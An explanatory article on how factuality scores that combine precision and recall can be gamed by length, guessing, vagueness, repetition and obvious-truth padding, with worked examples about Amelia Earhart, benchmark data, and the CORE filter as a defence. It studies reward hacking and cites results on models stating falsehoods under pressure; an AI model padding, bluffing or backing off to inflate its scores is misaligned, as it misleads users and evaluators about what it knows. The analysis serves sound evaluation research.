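# How length and specificity can game honesty scores that reward both completeness and accuracy

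## What it means to grade honesty on two sides

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. They answer questions fluently whether or not they have the facts, so researchers and developers grade their answers. Many grading schemes measure both accuracy, which is how much of what a model stated is right, and completeness, which is how much of what it should have stated is there. Developers use these scores to compare models and also to train them, and training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score. Better answers raise it, but sometimes a model can also raise it by adding, cutting or repeating text, or making it vaguer, in ways that leave the reader no better informed.

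### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks who Amelia Earhart was. A model could give any of these answers:

- Full: "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, born on 24 July 1897 in Atchison, Kansas. In 1932 she became the first woman to fly solo across the Atlantic. She disappeared over the Pacific in 1937."
- Short: "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator."
- Guessing: the full answer, plus her number of siblings, her first instructor's name, her total flying hours and her last radio message. The model made up all four details and got them wrong.
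- Vague: "Amelia Earhart was an American pilot from the Midwest, born in the late nineteenth century, who made famous flights in the 1930s and vanished on one of them."

To grade them, one splits each answer into *claims*, short statements that a grader can check one at a time. A *supported claim* is one that the grader's evidence bears out. *Factual precision*, the accuracy side, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims in the answer. *Factual recall*, the completeness side, is the share of what the model should have said that it did say, with support. If the eight claims in the full answer are what a good answer should contain, the scores come out like this:

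| Answer | Claims | Supported | Factual precision | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 100% | 25% |
| Guessing | 12 | 8 | 67% | 100% |
| Vague | 6 | 6 | 100% | 25% or 75% |

The vague answer has two possible recall figures because graders differ. One who wants the birth date will not accept "late nineteenth century" for it, and finds only two of the eight facts. One who merely counts supported claims against a target of eight finds six. (F1@K, a widely used score that combines precision and recall, counts in this second way, with K as the target.)

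Precision alone does not distinguish a full answer from a short or vague one, and it even favours saying nothing. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as perfectly truthful if, for every statement S, S is true whenever the system states it. A system that never states anything meets this definition. The paper therefore recommends that developers aim for systems whose statements are probably true and that would probably state whatever is true if someone asked. It compares these two aims to soundness and completeness in logic.

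Recall alone has the opposite fault. It gives the guessing answer the same score as the full one, and a model that is unsure of a fact can only gain by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse the simplest case, an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. This metric is usually called "accuracy", but it works as a completeness score because a blank scores the same as an error. Any answer with some chance of being right beats "I don't know", so a model that always bluffs outscores an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts. Bluffs also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would have been safe. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

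They propose penalizing errors. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level stated in the instructions. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. This threshold is the *break-even confidence*, and every score that combines the two sides has one, even if its designers never calculated it.

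### Length, detail level and specificity

When people call an answer "longer" or "more detailed", they may mean any of three things. *Length* is the number of words, *detail level* is the number of supported claims, and *specificity* is how much a single claim rules out.

Length, number of claims and specificity can vary independently. A model can use forty words on Earhart's birth date and still make only one claim about it. It can also change the specificity while keeping the length about the same and the number of claims fixed: "born in the 1890s" leaves 3,652 possible days, "born in July 1897" leaves 31, and "born on 24 July 1897" leaves one. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) also uses Earhart's birth date as an example, and similarly measures the information in a claim by how far it narrows the set of people or things that fit. For example, "born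 in London" narrows the set from all people to those born in London.

A more specific claim has more ways to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that for each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. A model that is unsure of the day can *back off*, which means replacing the claim with a less specific one that is more likely to be true. One rule for how far to back off is *calibrated specificity*, under which the model states each claim at the finest level of detail that its confidence or evidence supports. Suppose a model is 95% sure that an event happened in 1897, 90% sure of July 1897 and 40% sure of 24 July. If the required confidence is 85%, it should write "July 1897". "The 1890s" would also be safe, but it would withhold something the model has good reason to believe. This rule requires more than calibration, which *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li,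 Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines as a match between confidence and results: of the statements to which a model gives 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still make only claims that are too broad to be useful.

*Length gaming*, by contrast, means raising a score by adding or cutting text or claims without making the answer more informative or better supported. Five moves are open to a model that faces a two-sided score, and only some of them are suspect in themselves:

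- Omit a claim. Precision rises if the claim was likelier to be wrong than the rest of the answer, and recall falls if the claim was true and wanted.
- Back off. The claim is now safer, and a grader who counts claims without weighing them gives it full credit.
- Add guesses. Each one that happens to be right raises recall, and each one that is wrong lowers precision.
- Add obvious truths, such as that Earhart's aeroplanes had wings. These are almost certain to find support, so they can lift both sides of the score at once if the grader does not check for relevance.
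- Repeat. "She was born in 1897" and "her year of birth was 1897" are two supported claims to a grader that does not remove duplicates.

Omission and backoff are desirable when a model does not know the answer, but evasive when it does. The text can be identical in both cases, so a grader that sees only the text cannot tell them apart.

### The same trade-off in people

The tension between completeness and accuracy predates language models. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation normally expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under the maxims of Quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so. Under those of Quality, a speaker should not say anything they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. These maxims can conflict. In Grice's example, A is planning a holiday in France and asks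 where a friend lives. B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France," knowing that A needs more detail. The natural explanation is that B has no evidence for a more exact answer, so A concludes that B does not know the town.

That inference matters a good deal for backoff, because a reader who gets "the 1890s" from a cooperative source will conclude that the source does not have the year. If a model has the year but gives only the decade to protect its score, it misleads the reader with a true claim. Grice had a related worry that hearers who are told too much may assume the extra information has a point and look for it. But he was unsure whether the rule against excess should be a separate maxim, and he thought long-windedness a milder fault than saying what one believes false. On that view, accuracy should count for more than completeness, which Kalai and colleagues also want.

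Psychologists have measured how people weigh accuracy against informativeness. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had participants in three studies rank estimates of uncertain quantities, and the rankings fitted a model that adds accuracy and informativeness together. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), they describe respondents who saw two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the true number was 159. About 90% preferred "140–150", even though it excludes the true number. The narrow estimate was, if anything, the better guess, since its midpoint is 14 away from the truth and the wide range's is 16 away, so the preference should not be read as indifference to error. A grader who marks each range only as right or wrong would favor "50–300", which most respondents rejected.

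People also produce estimates that are too narrow. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 respondents for ranges that would contain the truth 95% of the time, the ranges contained it 43% of the time, and the median respondent would have had to make them 17 times wider to reach the target. The ranges were not significantly wider than those from another group told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Yaniv and Foster suggest one possible reason, which is that listeners reward an informative estimate when they hear it but find out only later, if at all, whether it was accurate. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* that people with little knowledge often gave more specific answers than their confidence justified, even when they could choose how specific to be. The option of answering "don't know" let them avoid the conflict between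 being specific and being confident in the answer.

A better scoring rule might correct this, but its weights are hard to choose. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* says that paying people for accuracy makes them widen their ranges, and that paying them for narrow ranges as well would help, but there is no obvious answer to how much. Designers of two-sided scores for language models face the same choice of weights.

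An early attempt to grade language models on both sides was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, which meant a model could score perfectly by answering "No comment" every time. They therefore rated informativeness too, and likened the two measures to precision and recall. A human participant gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and answers both true and informative to 87%. The best model, a version of GPT-3, scored 58% and 21%. Rewording GPT-3's instructions changed its truthfulness considerably, but the share of answers that were both true and informative stayed about the same. The gains in truthfulness came from answers that told the user little, and would have looked like progress if only truthfulness had been rated.

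### How preferences and scores train a model

A flawed score does limited damage when people only use it to compare finished models, but it does more when they use it to train one. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

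A *reward model* learns from comparisons between answers to score new ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, a human labeller picks the better one, and the developer collects many such choices. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is a hidden measure of quality, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal quality gives 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The data record which answer won but not why, so if labellers tend to pick the longer answer, length can become part of what the reward model scores, a fault called *length bias*.

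Reinforcement learning then uses the scores. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those it learned from. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. A program that splits an answer into claims, checks them and returns a two-sided score can replace the reward model, so the reward does not have to come from human preferences. Training can then exploit any gap in the program's checks.

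Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for the best possible model under the objective just described, the reward of an answer equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the probability the trained model gives the answer and π_ref is its probability under the starting model. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so a developer can train directly on pairs. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest updates on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The pairs may come from human labellers or from an automatic score, with the higher-scoring answer preferred. When they come from a score, DPO uses only which answer scored higher, so an answer that won by four obvious truths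 counts as preferred just as much as one that won by four hard facts.

### Supported claims and believed claims

Precision and recall measure *factuality*, the fit between an answer and the evidence, while honesty depends on how an answer relates to what the model believes. Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true. A model can make a supported claim it doesn't believe, as in a lucky guess, or an unsupported claim it does believe, as in a sincere mistake. Li and colleagues draw a stricter definition from the literature, in which an honest model knows what it does and does not know, and faithfully expresses what it knows. A two-sided score mixes self-knowledge and faithful expression with factual knowledge, so a model can improve its score just by learning more facts.

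The gap between accuracy and honesty can be large. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first put models in situations that gave them a reason to state something false, then asked them neutral questions about the same facts to establish what they believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The situations were designed to tempt the models, which date from early 2025 or before, so the result does not show how often a model contradicts its beliefs when someone asks it for a biography. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a rising factuality score as evidence of rising honesty.

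There is still a decent case for grading facts. Attributing beliefs to a model is difficult and contested, whereas anyone with the right sources can check a birth date. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard partly for this reason, and partly because a rule that required only honesty could reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. Belief-based tests can also miss deception. Ren and colleagues count false statements but not deception by withholding, so a model that withholds something it knows does not count as lying. Factual recall does fall when a fact is missing, but by the same amount whether the model withheld the fact or never knew it.

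## How claim-based scores work and when one more claim pays

Programs that grade long answers usually split the answer into claims, retrieve evidence for each claim, check the claim against that evidence, and combine the verdicts into a score. The first three steps determine which claims count as supported, and the last determines whether a model gains by adding a claim it is unsure of.

### From text to verdicts

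In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built such a pipeline for biographies. A language model first breaks each sentence into "atomic facts", statements that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse to score, since ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A search program then fetches relevant Wikipedia passages for each fact. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how a second model checks the fact. The model receives the top five passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?", and the program reads the verdict from its reply.

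The verdicts depend on which models do the checking. When Lage and Ostermann replaced the original commercial checking models with open ones, GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, although the ten models they compared kept the same order. Rankings seem to carry over between graders much better than absolute scores.

Biographies suit this method because nearly every sentence in them states a fact. Other answers contain advice, opinions and examples, so a grader that extracts everything will try to verify statements such as "I am 1000% better". *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only *verifiable* claims, each of which describes a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. The extracting model sees each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with names. Human annotators preferred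 VeriScore's list of claims to that of SAFE, an earlier grader, in 93% of 360 comparisons. To check each claim, VeriScore enters it into Google Search and gives up to ten results to a model, which marks the claim as supported only if the results support every part of it.

An unsupported claim need not be false. Human annotators checked 320 claims against search results and found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and 3% contradicted. VeriScore counts both inconclusive and contradicted claims as unsupported. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, a connection that no search result made. The supported claims tended to resemble encyclopedia text. In what follows, the chance that a claim is "right" means the chance that the grader finds support for it, which can be low for an obscure truth.

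### FActScore and short answers

FActScore measures factual precision. An answer with S supported facts out of T scores S/T, and FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts the model answered. Min and colleagues state three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap.

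They also admit that the score doesn't measure recall. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but omits how she got back into the line of succession. Their remedy is to report the share of declined prompts and the average number of facts alongside the score.

Their results show why those extra figures matter. Two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, had almost the same FActScore (39.7% and 38.9%), but Alpaca wrote 17 facts per biography and Vicuna wrote 46. Alpaca therefore gave roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported facts per biography, while Vicuna gave roughly 18 supported and 28 unsupported, so it is debatable which model served its readers better.

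The software that accompanies the paper adds a length penalty that the formula lacks. According to the release notes, which Safety CLI reposted, the penalty is meant to lower the scores of very short answers and resembles the one in BLEU, a machine translation score. In the code by Min (2023), an answer with more than ten facts keeps its precision as its score. If an answer has n facts, with n at most ten, the program multiplies its precision by exp(1 − 10/n). Ten facts is about two sentences, according to the *FActScore* page on PyPI, which hosts the software. The penalty is on by default, but users can switch it off.

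The multiplier climbs so steeply below ten facts that any extra claim raises the score, even a false one. The full answer about Amelia Earhart has eight claims, all supported, and scores exp(−0.25), or 0.78. With two invented claims added, eight of its ten claims are supported and it scores 0.80. This would rarely affect a comparison of biographies, which usually run well past ten facts, and according to the package's documentation, the penalty should leave most rankings unchanged. It could matter a good deal if someone used the default score to train a model on questions with short answers.

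### F1@K

Song and colleagues took a more systematic way of counting completeness from SAFE. They choose a number K, the number of supported claims at which an answer gets full marks for recall. With S supported claims out of T,

- precision is P = S / T,
- recall is R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K,
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is never far above the smaller of the two, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall, or the reverse. A model's VeriScore in a domain is its average F1@K over the answers.

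Applied to the four answers about Earhart, with K at 8, the scores compare as follows:

| Answer | Supported / all claims | Precision | FActScore with penalty | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 / 8 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Short | 2 / 2 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Guessing | 8 / 12 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Vague | 6 / 6 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

F1@K ranks the full answer first and the short one last, as most readers would. It also separates the two small models. With K at 26, the value Song and colleagues use for biographies, Vicuna would score about 0.50 and Alpaca about 0.32, though this comparison is rough because VeriScore extracts claims differently. The vague answer does well because F1@K doesn't measure specificity.

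### When one more claim pays

Suppose an answer has fewer than K supported claims. Then recall is S/K, and the formula simplifies:

F1@K = 2 · (S/T) · (S/K) / (S/T + S/K) = 2S / (T + K).

Now let the model add one claim that has probability p of being right. The total T rises by 1 whatever happens, and S rises by p on average, so the expected score becomes 2(S + p) / (T + 1 + K). This is higher than before exactly when

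p > S / (T + K),

and the right-hand side is half the current score. The break-even confidence for an answer that scores 0.6 is therefore 30%.

When S is below K, the break-even confidence, S/(T + K), is always below one half because S cannot exceed T. Adding a claim that is more likely right than wrong therefore always raises the expected score, and many claims that are more likely wrong than right raise it too. An empty answer scores 0 and has a break-even confidence of zero, so a model never gains by declining to answer under this score, as under plain accuracy.

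The weakest models can also raise their expected scores with the least reliable claims. In biographies, GPT-4o had the highest VeriScore of the sixteen models that Song and colleagues tested, at 56.7%, and the small model Gemma-2B had the lowest, at 4.6%. If an answer has GPT-4o's average score and fewer than 26 supported claims, adding a claim with a 28% chance of being right raises its expected score. At Gemma-2B's average, a 2.3% chance is enough.

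If the model's extra claims are all equally reliable, the bar never catches up with them as the score rises, because each claim with probability p of being right moves S/(T + K) closer to p and, on average, never past it. A model with a large stock of claims that are 40% likely to be right can therefore keep raising its expected score by adding them until it has K supported claims.

After that, recall is already 1 and only precision can change. The score becomes 2S / (S + T), and the exact condition for another claim to pay is

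p > S(S + T + 2) / ((S + T)(T + 1)).

For answers of realistic length, the break-even probability for a new claim is very close to the answer's precision, S/T. With 30 of 40 claims supported, it is 0.753, compared with a precision of 0.75. So once an answer has K supported claims, a new claim has to be about as reliable as the average claim already there to raise the expected score.

Take that answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, and let the model add 20 more, of which 8 are right. It now has 38 supported claims out of 60, and its precision has fallen from 75% to 63%. What happens to the score depends on K:

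| | Before (30 of 40) | After (38 of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| K = 64 | 60/104 = 0.577 | 76/124 = 0.613 |
| K = 32 | 60/72 = 0.833 | 2 · 0.633 / 1.633 = 0.776 |

The added claims are right 40% of the time. With K at 64, the break-even confidence starts at 29%, so adding them raises the score. With K at 32, it starts at 42%, slightly above the claims' accuracy, and jumps to about 70% once the answer has 32 supported claims. If K is 64 and the model keeps adding claims at the same accuracy, it will need 85 extra claims in all to bring the answer to 64 supported ones. By then, about half of the answer's claims are unsupported, and the score has risen to 0.68.

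### How K sets the length that pays

Nobody writes at a constant level of confidence, and a sensible model would start with what it knows best. To see how K affects the best length for such a model, suppose it is 99% sure of its first claim, 98% sure of its second, and so on down, one point at a time. If one treats the expected number of right claims as the actual number, the model gets its highest score by stopping here:

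| K | Claims in the best-scoring answer | Confidence in the last claim | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | about 12 | 88% | 1 |
| 32 | about 40 | 60% | 8 |
| 64 | about 66 | 34% | 22 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. When K is 11 or 32, the model stops adding claims because it has reached full recall. When K is 64, it stops before full recall because the probability that its next claim is right is less than half the current score. A designer who raises K therefore asks for longer answers and tolerates claims that are less likely to be right.

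For each domain, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that VeriScore extracts from the answers of all the models they compare. K is 32 for LongFact (a set of prompts that call for long factual answers), 26 for biographies, 21 for questions from Reddit's AskHistorians forum, and 11 for conversations that ChatGPT users shared. This usefully adapts K to the task, but the median counts all extracted claims, while recall counts only supported ones, so an answer of median length reaches full recall only if every claim in it is supported. Most answers are therefore in the range where the break-even confidence is half the score or less.

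Because K is a median, it also depends on which models are compared. If developers trained those models to write more, K would rise at the next count, and an answer that used to earn full recall would no longer do so. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score "favors longer outputs" and penalizes short, direct answers when other models pad theirs with extra information. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote 16 sentences per answer and had an average VeriScore of 56.0%, while another wrote 9 and had 43.5%, which Song and colleagues attribute to lower recall.

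Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reject K altogether. They call it a "semi-arbitrary constant" and argue that a median claim count is a poor estimate of how many claims a complete answer would contain. They also say that recall can exceed 1, but the formula Song and colleagues print caps it at 1. Their main objection still holds, because K measures how much models usually write, and there is no reason to expect that to match what a reader needs to know.

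Their alternative is to report precision and the number of supported claims side by side. On six sets of prompts, the model Qwen 2.5 32B averaged 51.4% precision and 21.9 supported claims. QwQ 32B, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, averaged lower precision (38.3%) but more supported claims (27.3). With F1@K, the ranking would depend on K. A rough calculation from the averages puts Qwen ahead when K is below about 74 and QwQ ahead when it is higher. Reporting both numbers avoids an arbitrary choice of K, but anyone who wants to rank models or train one still has to decide how many supported claims make up for a given loss of precision.

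### Short questions and a fixed penalty

Questions with a single short answer avoid the problem of splitting text into claims, but the same incentive appears. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right, again using the harmonic mean. If a model attempts T questions out of K and gets S right, the score is 2S / (T + K), which is the formula for F1@K with the number of questions in place of the claim target. The break-even confidence is again half the current score.

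Wei and colleagues warn that this score rewards a model for always guessing when it is at least 50% sure, a flaw they credit Adam Kalai, the first author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with pointing out. For the models they tested, the threshold was far lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got 28.9% of the questions right and 36.1% wrong, and left 35.0% unanswered, for a score of 35.0%. Guessing would have raised its score at any confidence above 17.5%. If it had answered every remaining question with a 20% chance of being right, its wrong answers would have risen from 36% to 64% of the total, and its score would have risen to 35.9%.

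*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses similar measures and acknowledges that plain accuracy rewards guessing, but still makes accuracy the main measure for these questions.

With a fixed penalty for errors, such as the t/(1 − t) points that Kalai and colleagues propose, the confidence threshold for answering stays at t however well or badly the model has done on other questions. Wei and colleagues suggest the same kind of score, and note that with a penalty of 9 points none of their models would have scored above zero. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the rule for training by giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the threshold at t.

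Even a penalty of 1 point, which sets the threshold at 50%, changes the picture. The last column below applies it to four of the models in Wei and colleagues' results:

| Model (2024) | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Harmonic mean | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
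| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o drops from second place to last, behind a model that got only one question in twenty right. A program that answered "I don't know" every time would score 0 in the last two columns, ranking last by the harmonic mean and first by the penalty. For hard questions where a wrong answer does real harm, the penalty's ranking may be correct. Even so, a penalty score needs to be reported with the share of right answers, just as FActScore needs to be reported with the number of facts.

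Wei and colleagues concede that the threshold t is also "somewhat arbitrary", but it seems easier to defend than K. It expresses how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which people who use a model for medical questions or pub quizzes can judge. Long answers could be graded this way too, by adding 1 point for each supported claim and subtracting t/(1 − t) for each unsupported one. In the example with 20 added claims, a threshold of 50% would lower the score from 20 to 16. But a model could raise such a total indefinitely by adding claims that nobody doubts, whereas F1@K at least stops rewarding extra recall at K.

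A model told to answer only when it knows may still guess, so the instruction can't reliably replace scoring that discourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. Their analysis suggests that such errors are to be expected for rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text used for a model's first stage of training appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after that stage. They also doubt that a few special tests for hallucination (plausible false statements) will help much while the main benchmarks still reward guesses.

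### AA-Omniscience

The best-known benchmark with a penalty is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, and scores range from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer has no effect. A score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the penalty is 1 point and the break-even confidence is 50%. That is stricter than F1@K ever is below its target, but a model still gains on average by guessing when it is just over 50% confident.

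When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* counted four positive scores among 40 models, with Gemini 3 Pro highest at 13. At the start of November 2026, the top scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Models have probably improved more than the difference in scores, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the improvement, since models do about equally well on the public and private questions.

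The leading models reached their scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 means it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong and given no full answer to the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its published hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 37%. On accuracy alone, Fable would lead by nine points. With a penalty for wrong answers, it would lead only if the penalty were about half a point or less, which amounts to accepting answers at 35% confidence.

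A model's hallucination rate can rise when it answers more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Suppose Fable correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its wrong answers would stay at 22% of the total, but it would have fewer refusals, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%.

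This affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of the index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. If the index simply adds these weighted percentages, the break-even confidence is about 58% for a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results. For a model with Fable's results, replacing a refusal with a correct answer raises both accuracy and the hallucination rate, and the two effects roughly cancel, so even an answer it was certain of would raise its score by almost nothing.

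## Inflating scores with obvious, repeated or vague claims

Adding a few obvious truths to an answer can raise its score from poor to perfect. Suppose a model pads the short, two-claim answer about Amelia Earhart by adding that she existed, was a person, had a name, breathed, had certain abilities and knew somebody. A grader that extracts every claim finds eight, all supported. With K at 8, F1@K rises from 0.40 to 1.00, and FActScore with its default penalty rises from 0.02 to 0.78. The full answer, with its dates and places, gets the same scores.

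Padding can also hide errors. Adding eight obvious truths to the guessing answer would take it from 8 supported claims out of 12 to 16 out of 20. Precision would rise from 67% to 80% and F1@K from 0.80 to 0.89, even though all four invented claims would remain. Padding can inflate both precision and recall because every supported claim earns the same credit, however little the reader learns from it.

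### Teaching a model to state the obvious

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how much a model can gain this way. They wrote sample biographies of five people in two styles. One style states uninformative truths, such as that the person has a name. The other repeats an easy fact in new words. For example, all twenty sentences in the sample on Kalki Koechlin amount to saying that she is Indian. They then had Mistral-7B, a small open model, generate more text in each style, and fine-tuned both Mistral and the older, weaker GPT-2 on that text. The fine-tuned models produced this padding in response to FActScore's ordinary request for a biography.

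Mistral's normal biographies had a factual precision of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for uninformative ones and 78.0% for repetitive ones. With SAFE, which checks claims against search results instead of Wikipedia, both kinds of padding scored above 80%. GPT-2 scored 82.2% on FActScore with uninformative text, well above Mistral's score for normal biographies. It scored only 35.4% with repetitive text, probably because a model has to generate at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

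In another test, Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from normal biographies, had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of them, and appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. Fewer than ten of these sentences were enough to give the falsified biographies higher precision than the clean ones. The models learned these tricks from examples, so the results show what graders accept but not whether a model would find the tricks by itself during training.

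### Keeping only distinct and surprising claims

CORE, the defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, is a filter between the extraction of claims and the checking of them. It gives each claim a weight and keeps the set of claims with the largest total weight, subject to two rules:

- No claim in the set may follow from another claim in the set.
- At least a chosen share of the claims must follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against claims that the extractor distorted.

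A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another applies both rules.

The rule against claims that follow from each other removes repetition. "She was born in 1897" and "her year of birth was 1897" imply each other, so only one can stay, and the twenty sentences about Koechlin shrink to a few claims at most. But the rule doesn't determine which claim to keep. "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", and the filter might keep the vaguer claim if all claims had equal weight.

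The weights settle this, and they also deal with trivia. The weight of a claim c is

w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is a list of things that are true of more or less anyone the question could be about. For biographies, the list has nine entries, including "X is a person", "X breathes", "X exists" and "somebody knows X". A claim that is certain given these statements has a weight of zero. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of one half weighs 0.69, and a claim with a probability of one in a thousand weighs 6.9. In practice, a language model estimates the probability of the claim given each entry separately, and CORE uses the smallest of the resulting weights, so one entry that makes the claim likely is enough to mark it as obvious. CORE then subtracts a small constant, which pushes the weights of trivial claims below zero and so out of the set.

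Because the filter gives priority to surprising claims, a model can't protect its score by adding a vague claim to a specific one. If it writes "born on 24 July 1897" and adds "born in the 1890s" to be safe, CORE keeps only the exact date, and if that is wrong, the model gets no credit for the decade. Listing alternatives fails for a similar reason. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a coin that "lands head and tail", from which an extractor also draws "lands head" and "lands tail". By their count, ordinary precision would be 50%. CORE keeps a compound claim instead of its parts when the compound is less likely than the product of the parts' probabilities, so here it keeps only the impossible claim and the score is 0.

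The table gives Mistral's factual precision without and with CORE:

| Topic and grader | Normal | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% → 61.3% | 84.8% → 29.6% | 80.6% → 14.5% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% |
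| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% |

With CORE, padded text scores below normal text in every row, and the falsified biographies never scored higher than the clean ones, however much padding they contained. Normal answers lose little precision except in medicine, where they lose 12 points, so the claims CORE removed there must have been supported more often than those it kept. Some were presumably trivia or repeats, but others may have been general advice a patient would want.

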